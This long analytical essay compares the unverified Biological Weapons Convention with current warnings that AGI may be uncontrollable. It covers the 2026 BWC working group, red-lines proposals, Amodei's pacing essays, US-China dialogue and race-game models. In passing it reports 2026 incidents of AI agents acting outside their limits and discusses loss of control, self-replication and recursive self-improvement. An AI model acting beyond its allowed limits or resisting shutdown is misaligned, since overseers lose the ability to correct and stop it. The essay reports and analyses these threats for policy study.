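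Russia answers such reports by attacking the evidence. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Lodges Arms Control, Nonproliferation Concerns* reports that Maria Zakharova, the Foreign Ministry's spokeswoman, dismissed the 2021 edition as "information noise," saying it lacked conclusive proof and left out American failings. Her criticism of the published proof had some merit, but Soviet officials had said much the same in the 1980s, when the accusation was true.

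After invading Ukraine in 2022, Russia alleged that American-financed laboratories there were developing components of biological weapons, which Ukraine denied. Russia then complained to the Security Council under Article VI, the only time any government has used that procedure. The UN's disarmament chief told the Council that she knew of no biological weapons programme in Ukraine and that the UN had neither the mandate nor the capacity to investigate. In November 2022 the Council rejected a Russian resolution to set up a commission of inquiry. Only China voted with Russia, while the United States, Britain and France voted against and the other ten members abstained.

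The United States did fund the laboratories in Ukraine. It paid for safer storage of dangerous microbes and for disease tracking, the kind of help it had once given former Soviet weapons scientists. In June 2026 Tulsi Gabbard, the departing Director of National Intelligence, released material on this funding. *Russia Hopes for Concrete Moves From US on Biolabs* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reports that the funding covered laboratories in more than 30 countries. *Россия не получила ответов от США и Украины по теме биолабораторий*, from the Russian newspaper Kommersant, puts the number in Ukraine at about 40. Kommersant adds that the laboratories studied pathogens, but neither article mentions a weapon.

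Russia has still kept pressing the charge. In September Sergei Ryabkov, a deputy foreign minister, told journalists that Washington's failure to answer proved it could not dispute Russia's facts. On 20 October another Foreign Ministry official, Konstantin Vorontsov, repeated the demand for answers at the General Assembly, according to RT's *МИД* (2026). The charge is very weakly supported, but no impartial body has the standing authority to examine it and say so. The same lack of inspection once protected a real Soviet programme.

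### The working group

In 2022 the parties agreed to discuss verification again. Their review conference set up a working group on strengthening the convention, with compliance and verification among its seven topics. The group decides by consensus, so any one government can block a decision.

In February 2026, CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) recorded a clear consensus that the next review conference, due in 2027, should create a further group to work on compliance and verification. Delegates disagreed about its scope. The American delegation wanted to limit it to Articles I and II, which cover the ban and the duty to destroy stocks. Other governments wanted it to cover all the convention's provisions. For some, that meant including Article X, on sharing biology for peaceful purposes, so that a country that refuses to export equipment would also have to answer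 for its conduct.

The wording "possible legally-binding measures" caused more trouble, although the parties had already accepted it in 2022. Some delegations held that voluntary verification cannot be effective. Others thought a binding core could be combined with looser measures. The United States questioned the wording when the group met again in August.

CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) names Iran and Russia as the two delegations that had raised objections in recent sessions, while the vast majority broadly supported the draft's direction. Other delegations also obstructed the work. On the first day, several would not formally confirm texts they had accepted informally, and the chairman, the Brazilian ambassador Frederico Meyer, sent delegates home early to consider whether they wanted to be serious.

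The August session ended on the 21st with only a procedural report. According to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026), the convention's secretariat calculated that delegates had agreed, at least informally, on 93.5 per cent of the draft. That figure overstates their progress, because no paragraph is final until the whole text is agreed, and the remaining passages include the hardest disputes. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who had presided in 2022, said he was still optimistic but warned that without agreement "the whole process risks imploding".

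The last planned session runs from 7 to 11 December 2026. Success there would create a scientific advisory body, a body to promote cooperation, and a group to discuss verification, but no inspectors. Meyer has worried that some decisions might have to wait for the 2032 review conference unless the 2027 conference can put them into effect at once. Individual delegates have begun to ask whether another forum might work better, and Richard Guthrie, who writes the CBW Events reports, thinks the Geneva Protocol would be an obvious choice. That might improve investigations of alleged attacks, but the Protocol forbids only use, so it would not help with a secret stockpile.

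### An AI verification system

On 23 September 2025, the United States seemed to reverse its 2001 position when President Donald Trump told the General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the convention by pioneering "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". He did not explain how the system would work. Fluegel (2025), in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, urged governments to stop analysing the details and use the political opening. Dmitry Peskov, the Russian president's spokesman, welcomed the idea warmly, according to Responsible Statecraft.

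The opening has so far led to very little. The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* reports that the United States submitted no working paper on the proposal in Geneva in December 2025. On 15 December Thomas DiNanno, an under secretary of state, spoke at a lunchtime event alongside the annual meeting of the parties. Russia, whose spokesman had praised the American idea, blocked the agenda, which cut the meeting from three days to one.

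DiNanno quoted Nixon's 1969 warning that mankind already carried too many of "the seeds of its own destruction". He suggested that AI could help governments fill in their annual declarations, flag worrying research, watch supply chains and detect outbreaks early. At the end he called for new thinking on verification, but did not mention AI there. When a questioner asked how anyone could test such a system or keep confidence in it, the speakers avoided the question. In August 2026 CBW Events recorded that the United States objected to the words "legally-binding", but recorded no American proposal on AI.

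Some of the uses DiNanno listed are practical. SIPRI (2026) examines AI for monitoring laboratory activity, classifying exports and preparing declarations. But software can only compare information that somebody supplies, and the declarations are voluntary in practice. The Institute for National Strategic Studies notes that they vary in quality and participation is uneven. A government with a secret programme would leave it out of its declaration. AI might still find discrepancies in trade records or scientific publications, as inspectors in Iraq did in import records, but the inspectors could then visit the site and demand an explanation. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* makes the related legal point that AI cannot create a verification regime the parties have not agreed to.

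### Two readings of the record

The convention had 189 parties by 2025. In 1969 many governments openly reserved the right to retaliate with biological weapons, but no state now claims a right to them. Even governments that accuse each other agree that having them would be a crime, and Russia presents its charges against Washington as a defence of the treaty. Guthrie argues that biological weapons have spread less than many people feared over the past half-century, and that the convention had a major part in this. He may be right about the convention, but governments may also have avoided the weapons because they agreed with Nixon's officials that there was little use for them. Signing the convention did not stop the Soviet leaders, who expected the weapons to improve, from pursuing them.

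Nobody can prove that every state has given up biological weapons. The Soviet case shows that public denials are poor evidence. The parties rely instead on national intelligence agencies, which underestimated the Soviet programme and in 2003 reported Iraqi weapons that did not exist.

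## How AGI came to be described to governments as uncontrollable

On 22 September 2025, the day before Trump offered to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention with AI, a coalition of scientists, former ministers and campaign groups launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines. They asked governments to ban the most dangerous uses and behaviours of AI, and the organisers cite the convention as proof that hostile powers can agree on such bans. Many signatories fear that companies will soon build systems nobody can control. They worry about artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that matches people across most intellectual work, and even more about superintelligence, which would far surpass people.

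### What "loss of control" means

Loss of control happens when an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot reliably correct or stop it. If a program fails to follow an instruction and an engineer switches it off, that is a malfunction, perhaps a serious one, but not a loss of control.

When Nixon's officials called biological weapons uncontrollable, they meant that the user could not confine the effects. A microbe does not plan or try to resist containment. People who warn about loss of control of AI expect the trouble to come from the system's own decisions, possibly while its developer is using it for ordinary work. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, who signed the red lines call, says AI is the first technology that can make decisions and invent ideas by itself, and so might escape its makers.

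Loss of control also differs from misuse. When a terrorist gets an AI system to help him make a biological weapon, the system is under his control, and the danger comes from how he uses it. Governments usually hear warnings about both together, but a rule that prevents one may do little to prevent the other.

Advocates disagree about how hard control would be. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist and another signatory, has argued in a book that people could never fully control a superintelligence. In a post quoted in *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* (Smith, 2026), Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, says that nobody yet has a plan for making one safe, and puts the chance that AI will kill everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, thinks developers can keep control if they are careful and have enough time. Of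 the three, only Yampolskiy claims that superintelligence is uncontrollable by nature. Hubinger and Amodei describe unfinished work, which a government could in principle fund or wait for.

### From an extinction warning to calls for a ban

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published an open letter asking companies to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months. Its signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the companies refused, and asked whether people should risk losing control of their civilisation. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, recalls seeing little sense in a pause then, because the models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to much effect, so researchers could have learned little about the danger by studying them.

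The best-known warning came that May, when the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation, published a single sentence ranking the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, as did Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists who founded modern AI. The sentence did not explain how AI might cause extinction, mention control or propose a treaty. These omissions probably made it easier to sign, but they also meant that a minister could have blamed the danger on terrorists, an enemy state or the machines themselves.

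The UN Security Council first met to discuss AI in July 2023. According to ThePrint's *UN Security Council holds first meeting to address risks of artificial intelligence*, China wanted to keep the technology from turning into a "runaway horse", while the United States was concerned about censorship and repression. In November, within eight months of the first open letter, 28 governments and the European Union met at Bletchley Park in England and acknowledged in a declaration that serious risks might come from deliberate misuse or from unintended problems of control. The United States and China both signed.

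The red lines call of 2025 was more specific. Its signatories say that many experts expect "meaningful human control" to become increasingly difficult in the coming years, and they want an international agreement by the end of 2026 on clear limits that outsiders can verify. The OECD notes that leading AI scientists had already asked for red lines. The organisers' examples include a ban on systems that copy or significantly improve themselves without human authorisation. They also include a "termination principle", taken from guidelines of 2018, which would forbid developing any system that its operators could not immediately shut down after losing control of it.

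The organisers do not endorse any particular red line and leave the definitions to scientists and diplomats. That helped them assemble an unusually broad coalition, including OpenAI's chief scientist, the heads of Chinese research institutes and a former director of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. It also postponed the hardest part, because a government can't comply with a termination principle until somebody explains how to test for it. The organisers say the same six dangers came up in each of their later workshops. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks Athens 2025 Report* (2026) gives loss of control its own chapter, separate from biological and other weapons of mass destruction.

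Bengio addressed the Security Council later in September 2025. But according to the United Nations' *'Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It', Cautions Secretary-General*, the speakers saw an existential threat mainly in people misusing or weaponising AI, especially armed forces, more than in what AI might do by itself.

Other campaigners wanted to prevent superintelligence altogether. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued that any superintelligence built with current methods would kill everyone, and that only an international halt would prevent this. Their institute later published a draft treaty that would limit how much computing power anyone could use to train a system. In October 2025 Hinton, Bengio and thousands of others signed a statement from the Future of Life Institute calling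 for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and controllably, and the public strongly supports it. The statement puts the burden of proof on developers, though critics of the warnings think the people who issue them should bear it.

### Warnings from inside the companies

In 2026 the most prominent warnings came from the companies building the systems. In June Anthropic reported that AI might be able to design and train its own successors within two years, a process called recursive self-improvement. The same month Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, contrasted the speed of AI with the slowness of political institutions. According to The Decoder, he wanted qualified outsiders to test every advanced model for four dangers, including loss of control, and a government agency to be able to block unsafe ones.

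In July more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the American government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination, according to a summary by the Institute for Progress, an American research organisation. They were concerned about systems that design their successors faster than anyone can understand or control them. Peter Wildeford, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Fortune (2026) that they wanted the option of slowing down later, not a pause. A government could accept this modest request without deciding whether the technology was controllable.

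Several companies disclosed in 2026 that AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, had acted outside their limits. Advocates cite these incidents as evidence that control can fail. In September the sponsors of three American state AI safety laws called such behaviour a "warning shot" in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (New York State Assembly, 2026).

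Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic that month, accusing it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Paul Christiano had long expected AI to develop gradually and researchers to make it safe, but he now saw a "meaningful risk" of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control very soon, according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026). His warning is more informative than a repeated one because he had changed his mind, but it is still one expert's judgement.

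Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. He gave two reasons for slowing the pace at which companies improve their models. AI had begun to help build the next generation of AI, and the recent incidents suggested to him that a more capable system with the same faults could do catastrophic damage. He proposed three steps:

- Companies would give outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access to check their safety practices. Anthropic committed itself to this without waiting for the others.
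- Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with help from their governments.
- Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance.

On 23 September Amodei spoke by video to the Security Council, at a meeting France convened. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dario Amodei asks UN Security Council to back a ban on AI-made biological weapons*, reports that it was the Council's first meeting specifically about the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. Amodei named misuse and loss of control as the two main dangers and said that badly managed AI could be "a risk to humanity as a whole". But the first agreement he suggested was a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, which deals only with misuse. Hinton, Bengio and other researchers followed with a paper on 28 September.

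### Who cites the biological weapons ban

The organisers of the red lines call use the Biological Weapons Convention only as evidence that rival states can reach an international agreement. They write that governments negotiated and ratified it at the height of the Cold War, which proves that "cooperation is possible despite mutual distrust and hostility", though Washington and Moscow were improving their relations at the time. They praise the chemical weapons treaty of 1997 for adding inspectors, but in that passage they do not mention that the Soviet Union broke the biological one. They evidently don't want to copy the convention's lack of checks, because they ask for auditable verification and suggest a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that states are not diverting nuclear material to weapons.

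Other advocates prefer different precedents. UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the Security Council in 2025 that the world had met earlier dangers with rules on nuclear arms and aviation safety, according to the United Nations transcript. Amodei modeled his June proposal on the American aviation regulator. His precedent for limiting recursive self-improvement was the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to cap their nuclear missiles, according to *Who gets to set AI's speed?* in The New Indian Express.

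The same newspaper describes Amodei's four levels of possible agreement with China, which run from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause. Here biological weapons are something AI might help to make. The proposed ban relies on the existing one and is attractive because governments already agree about the weapon.

Advocates who warn governments that AGI may be uncontrollable rarely cite Nixon's 1969 decision, even though he called biological weapons "potentially uncontrollable". One reason may be that they mostly seek agreements between rivals, whereas Nixon acted alone. Anthropic, like Nixon, did not wait for others when it committed to outside evaluators, but Amodei cited banking, where supervisors sometimes work inside the banks they regulate. DiNanno quoted Nixon in December 2025 while proposing to use AI against biological weapons, not while warning that AI was uncontrollable.

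### The case against the warnings

Some critics reply that nobody has shown that loss of control will happen. *America doesn't need Dario Amodei's permission to build* (2026), published by the conservative American outlet Blaze Media, recalls that in 2019 OpenAI, where Amodei was then research director, withheld the full version of GPT-2 for fear of fake news, impersonation and spam. It argues that GPT-2 now looks primitive and did no great harm, so Americans should demand evidence before they accept the next forecast. The example is weaker than it looks, because OpenAI feared misuse of a feeble system, not a system escaping its makers. But the demand for evidence is fair, since Amodei concedes that the worst incident of 2026 hurt nobody and did minimal economic damage, and his case depends on what a more capable system might do.

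Alberto Romero, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, leaves open whether the incidents came from an uncontrollable technology or from "good old-fashioned industry-wide negligence". He considers the difference irrelevant to the politics, but it matters a great deal to the claim that AGI is uncontrollable. A government can require careless companies to improve their security, much as it does with chemical plants, but if competent engineers also fail, better security would only delay further incidents.

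Critics also question the companies' motives. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) points out that Anthropic had reportedly filed for a stock market listing days before its June warning. Blaze Media argues that large firms can bear the cost of regulation more easily than new competitors. These are good reasons for governments to seek independent advice, but they do not show that the warnings are false, and one of the people who gave them, Coxon, had left the company.

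Amodei (2026) makes the strongest claim that engineering can solve the problem. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published that November, he says the size of the risk depends on how developers train a model, how well they can see what happens inside it, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. He thinks the right choices can make the risks very small. He considers a halt infeasible and undesirable, but says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

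Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but complains that Amodei asserts the rest without arguing for it. Mowshowitz adds that Amodei has to believe it, because nothing else would justify his company's strategy of building the technology to set a good example. Neither can settle the question from present systems, because they disagree about whether methods that work on models weaker than people will work on models stronger than people.

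The objection with the most influence on governments is that a rival might build AGI first. "Whoever wins AI, wins," Trump said in September, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that if China took the lead, "Nothing else would matter." Amodei partly agrees. He wants to keep restricting China's access to advanced chips and has written that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger to the world. This makes his message more persuasive to Washington but much less persuasive to Beijing.

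The New Indian Express examines the conflict with a model of a two-player race by researchers at KU Leuven, a Belgian university, and the Future of Life Institute. Its four variables are the gap between the players, the winner's advantage, the harm from losing control, and uncertainty about whether the prize exists. Depending on these variables, both players pause, both race, both would rather pause but each fears that the other won't, or the leader pauses while the laggard races to catch up. The newspaper places Amodei's proposal in the last of these situations, because he expects China to keep going and wants to hold it back with export controls. In the model, however, that situation ends when the laggard comes to fear a catastrophe more, not when it runs short of chips. Every claim that the winner takes everything also makes an agreement less rational for both sides.

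If the model is right, convincing China's leaders of the warning matters more than convincing American voters. Smith reaches the same conclusion and wants to make China "properly scared". In a letter to the Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, Falcucci suggests emphasising what both sides stand to lose, because a government that Amodei has called a grave danger is unlikely to welcome his invitation.

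The newspaper also raises the problem of verification. Satellites could count the missiles that SALT limited, but a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where an AI is answering users' questions.

### How governments answered

Trump rejected the September warning within days. He called fear of AI a "hoax" and asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. On 14 September he described calls for government to slow AI down as part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States, according to WYSO's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026).

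The Chinese foreign ministry objected the same day to "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition". Global Times, a state newspaper, called Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook" for containing China. Romero attributes the phrase to Xi Jinping. In these replies, Chinese officials objected to American restrictions and to being cast as the threat, but did not claim that AI was easy to control. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society asked what cooperation on safety would look like if the United States also restricted China's access to advanced computing.

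The two governments were nevertheless already talking about AI. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported exchanges during trade consultations shortly before Xi's visit to Washington. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reported that after the summit the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", due to meet by November. China called it an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026).

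On 29 September Trump and the leaders of six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that it provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it. Amodei wrote in November that its measures were similar to his own proposal for evaluators. Trump could therefore accept part of what Amodei proposed while rejecting the warning behind it.

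In a speech reported on 11 November, Bessent said that the US and China would set up a direct channel to warn each other of serious incidents, and that they expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. They would also share ways of keeping human judgment "firmly in command of this technology", as quoted in Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). He wanted no illusions about the rivalry, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*, and said that the dialogue would continue in Shenzhen, where Trump was to meet Xi for the third time that year.

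After that meeting Bessent said the two presidents had agreed that people must always take part in military decisions that use AI. No written statement recorded this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The two countries had already agreed in 2024 that people, not AI, should control nuclear weapons. Both understandings limit what commanders may hand over to a machine, but neither would help a company whose system did not stop when told to.

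American officials now use "superintelligence", or "SI", to mean AI in general, so the word no longer implies a warning. In Shenzhen, Trump called the technology "almost completely good", said "we have to watch it", and opposed any "globalist regulation" that might stifle it. In the remarks that VOA reported, he did not mention a system that people could not stop.

On 22 November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that it was hard to imagine people keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than they are. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, replied that lawmakers should pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Amodei asked for less in his November essay, proposing a law that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside the companies, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and a slower pace of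 development overall.

The Institute for Progress has recommended using the dialogue with China to draft joint guidelines on rapid AI progress and prepare ways to verify them. Neither government has included verification in its announcements about the talks so far, although a channel for reporting incidents depends on each side admitting its own incidents.

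## What the two outcomes suggest about calling AGI uncontrollable

Nixon gave up biological weapons more than two years before there was a treaty to sign, and the Soviet leaders approved their larger programme before they signed the Biological Weapons Convention. The two governments' motives are therefore a better guide than the treaty to how a government might react when told that AGI is uncontrollable. Campaigners who want governments to limit AI mostly cite the convention as a lesson about treaties. Researchers on AI agreements have written little about the motives, so applying them to AGI is largely inference.

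### The convention as a precedent for AI

Some advocates draw only a modest conclusion from the precedent. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker cites the biological and chemical weapons conventions alongside the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Montreal Protocol, which banned gases that damage the ozone layer. The speaker uses these examples to argue that governments have done somewhat similar things before, but warns against taking them as reassurance that a ban on superintelligence would work.

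Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, gives a reason to draw on several treaties. Unrestricted AI might kill everyone, a danger Finke compares to those of nuclear and biological weapons, but limiting it might also slow countries' economic growth, as environmental rules can. The Biological Weapons Convention is a good precedent for limiting a dangerous technology, but a poor one for getting countries to accept economic losses, because hardly anyone lost money when armies gave up biological weapons.

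*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) counts biological weapons among the successes of arms control but acknowledges that even the best bans have failed to restrain rogue regimes and terrorists. This understates the problem, because the largest violator was one of the three governments that held the treaty documents.

Other researchers use the convention as a warning. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) blames the long concealment of Biopreparat on the lack of robust verification and on the treaty's reliance on self-reporting by governments. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) predicts that military AI would be harder to check than biology because software is intangible, developers change it quickly, its supply chains are complicated, and outsiders would struggle to tell civilian from military uses.

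These critics are right that the convention could not detect cheating, but the lack of inspectors does not explain why anyone in Moscow wanted biological weapons. *Governing dual-use technologies* also repeats the claim that the Soviet Union had agents ready for intercontinental missiles, which Leitenberg rejects. The version now circulating among AI researchers is therefore somewhat more dramatic than the evidence supports.

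### Would the conditions of 1969 hold for AGI?

Nuclear weapons made it easier to give up biological ones, but AGI has no obvious substitute. Governments want it for war, but also for economic growth and science, which nuclear weapons don't provide. Nuclear weapons might at least protect a country that chose not to build AGI from a rival that did, but the main argument for racing assumes that they would fail. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024), a critique of the idea that the United States should race to build superintelligence, points out that the first country to build it would gain a decisive advantage only if it could undermine its enemies' ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons.

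Less general AI is a more promising substitute. Katzke and Futerman think that several specialised systems, each better than people in its own field, might bring economic benefits similar to AGI's. They also distinguish a race to superintelligence from the ordinary wish to stay ahead in technology, which the United States could satisfy without such a race. A President could then argue, somewhat as Nixon's officials did, that the country can get what it needs from tools it trusts more. But a government would want to see the specialised systems do the work before it gave up AGI.

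The comparison fails most clearly on military value. Officials in 1969 saw little use for a weapon that took days to work, whereas people who want to race to superintelligence expect it to be very useful. Katzke and Futerman quote Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who expects those who have it to "wield complete dominance over those who don't". In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI.

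Nobody can test these claims yet, because AGI does not exist. Katzke and Futerman argue that the advantage would be decisive only if capability jumped suddenly, because rivals could otherwise keep pace. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), the preprint behind the KU Leuven model of a two-player race, also cites researchers who doubt that the winner would gain so much. But governments act on what they expect a technology to become, as the Soviet leaders did in 1971.

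There may still be a military argument for restraint. The officials of 1969 gave more weight to the unreliability of biological weapons than to the danger to humanity. An army would have little use for an AI system that might ignore its orders, and generals might take that more seriously than a warning about extinction. This argument would persuade them for less time than it did in 1969, because engineers may correct a model's faults before an army depends on it, whereas testing could not have made an infection take effect within an hour.

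AGI also has far more defenders. In 1969 only the Joint Chiefs wanted to keep the biological programme, and they gave way in one meeting. Roussel and colleagues cite the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington research organisation, which objected that a unilateral ban on superintelligence would "hand an enormous advantage to China". It pointed to the head of Alibaba, who had just announced a plan for superintelligence backed by more than $53 billion. Finke expects companies to work hard to satisfy any condition for lifting a limit on AI, whatever its purpose.

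Laird's willingness to give up biological weapons, partly to protect the chemical arsenal, suggests how such a coalition might split. AI companies could similarly give up superintelligence if they came to believe that public fear of it threatened their ordinary products. Some of their leaders have asked for limits while continuing to build the technology.

Nixon could close a weapons plant and turn laboratories over to cancer research without holding back medicine. Katzke and Futerman consider how far a government could do the same with AI, using two tests from research on arms control. One is how easily outsiders can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and the other is how widely it has spread through the economy and the armed forces. They expect a treaty on AI in general to fail both tests. They think a treaty on superintelligence could pass, because building it would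 take the largest data centres and no economy yet depends on it.

However, no economy depends on a technology before it exists, so that part of the argument would apply to almost anything new. Companies are also approaching superintelligence by improving models they already sell, and a training run for next year's product might produce it. A government could set a limit based on computing power, as *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) and similar proposals do, but the limit would separate allowed from forbidden work within a single commercial industry.

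The prospect of losing civilian benefits has already changed the kind of agreement that advocates propose. According to Finke, most proposals to limit AI would make the limits temporary. The parties to the biological convention promised never to make the weapons "in any circumstances", and nobody planned to allow them once they were safe enough. Finke recommends a fixed period of restraint, during which a new organisation would work out when development could safely resume. Governments would give up much less than Nixon did, but companies that expected the limits to lapse could use the period to prepare to race.

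The political gain is the hardest to judge. Roussel and colleagues report a poll by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. In that poll, 64 per cent of Americans supported this position. They also cite a Reuters/Ipsos poll as corroboration, but it dates from 2023 and found that 61 per cent thought AI threatened humanity, which is not the same as supporting a ban. A President might still win praise for acting on such fears. But few voters knew about the weapons Nixon gave up, whereas a limit on AGI would have visible losers, and opponents would blame it for Chinese successes.

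### An example with invented numbers

A simple calculation shows how these conditions affect the force of a warning. Suppose a government thinks it has a chance *p* of keeping control of what it builds. Success is worth V, failure costs L, and abstaining is worth A. On average, building is then worth pV − (1 − p)L, so the government gains by building when

p > (A + L) / (V + L)

The figures in the table are invented, and only their relative sizes matter. Failure costs 200 in every row.

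| Situation | V | A | Chance of control needed to build |
|---|---|---|---|
| A weapon of little use, with no rival expected to build it | 5 | 0 | 0.98 |
| A very valuable system, with no rival expected to build it | 100 | 0 | 0.67 |
| A very valuable system that a rival is expected to build and control | 100 | −80 | 0.40 |
| The same, but the rival has only an even chance of keeping control | 100 | −140 | 0.20 |

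The top row resembles the American view of biological weapons in 1969. A government that is 95 per cent sure it can control the weapon should still give it up, because even a small chance of losing control outweighs such a small prize. Nobody has to prove that the weapon is uncontrollable. If the prize is worth 100, the same government should build, and an adviser who wants to stop it has to lower its confidence in control below two thirds.

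Once the government expects a rival to build, it should build too, even if it thinks it will probably fail. Abstaining no longer preserves the status quo, because the rival may win and use its advantage. In the bottom row, the rival may also lose control and the disaster may spread, so a government that abstains loses 80 half the time and 200 the other half. This makes building more attractive. If one country was certain to build and both had the same chance of keeping control, each would prefer to be the builder, however poor that chance was, because disaster would be equally likely either way.

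The warning's effect therefore depends on what the listener believes about the rival. If a minister is convinced both that AGI is dangerous and that China will build it anyway, the warning gives them a reason to hurry. Making the disaster sound worse does not dissuade a minister who expects to suffer from it no matter who causes it.

Katzke and Futerman reach a similar result with their own numbers. They suppose that the United States sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence. If it abstains, it sees a 20 per cent chance that China will build it, an outcome they treat as equally disastrous. A state that cares above all about survival would then build, even though building endangers humanity. But they do not accept that either country has to build, because how likely China is to build depends partly on whether it expects the United States to.

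They call the situation a trust dilemma, meaning that each side would rather hold back if the other does, but would rather race than be left behind. In their illustration, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a country should hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that the other will too. Imperfect inspection could provide that much confidence.

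The result depends heavily on valuing racing alone at only 2. If it were worth 9, a country would need better than even odds that its rival was holding back before it did the same, and if it were worth more than 10, the country would race even against a rival it trusted completely. Katzke and Futerman set the figure low because they believe that a lone racer would risk war, loss of control and the end of its own political system. The Soviet leaders evidently thought that having biological weapons alone was worth a good deal, and their treaty partner's compliance did not deter them.

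Roussel and colleagues give the most detailed version. They compare the harm from losing control with the value of winning safely, and assume that racing carries a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe, a figure derived from surveys of researchers' opinions. In their model, a state that pauses gives up speed but may still win, and the danger comes only from a racer that wins. Suppose two states are equally capable, the winner takes everything, and there is little uncertainty about the technology. Each state will then pause if the other does once the harm from losing control is about 1.6 times the value of winning. It will pause even if the other races only when the harm reaches about 8.9 times that value.

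For the very valuable system in the table, the loss from failure is twice the gain from success. That ratio falls between these thresholds, so neither country would stop alone but both might stop together. For the weapon of little use, the ratio is 40, far above both thresholds. On this model, unilateral renunciation like Nixon's is rational for a nearly worthless weapon, and for a valuable one only if the possible disaster is enormous.

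Roussel and colleagues think governments' estimates of the harm from losing control are rising, and cite expert statements, polls and official action since 2023. Some of that evidence is out of date, since it includes President Joe Biden's executive order on AI safety, which Trump revoked in January 2025. Their model also treats the harm from losing control as a fact that both countries know. They admit this gap, which the Soviet case makes look serious, and leave it to later work to give each side its own beliefs.

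### How a rival might hear the warning

Brezhnev's officials worked in a system where people expected American deceit, and KGB officers called Nixon's renunciation false even though he asked for nothing in return. A Chinese official who hears an American call AGI uncontrollable may likewise suspect a trick. Finke assumes the leading American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, so a proposal that everybody stop would come from the country in front. Chinese state media have already described Amodei's plan as a way of containing their country.

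An American speaker could propose that the United States give up more. The FAR.AI speaker says the Non-Proliferation Treaty compensated countries that gave up nuclear weapons by letting them use nuclear power. An AI agreement might similarly offer the lagging country access to safe systems or to the benefits of the leader's models. Export controls instead restrict access, and a rival will probably give them more weight than an essay.

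A rival could also accept the warning and treat the lack of control as an engineering problem. In Moscow, Ovchinnikov answered doubts about biological weapons by promising that new science would produce better weapons. A similar answer to the warning about AGI would be more plausible, because many of the people giving the warning are working on control and say that it might succeed. An ambitious institute director in any country could tell the leadership that foreigners have failed to control their systems and that a well-funded laboratory at home would do better.

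Such a director might be right. Progress on control raises a government's chance of success, and in the invented example it eventually makes building the rational choice. That is fine if the control is real, but the person who judges whether the control problem has been solved may also be the person asking for money, as Ovchinnikov was. Finke suggests that countries could appoint a council of AI safety experts to decide when limits should end, but expects governments to resent giving up so much of their own judgement.

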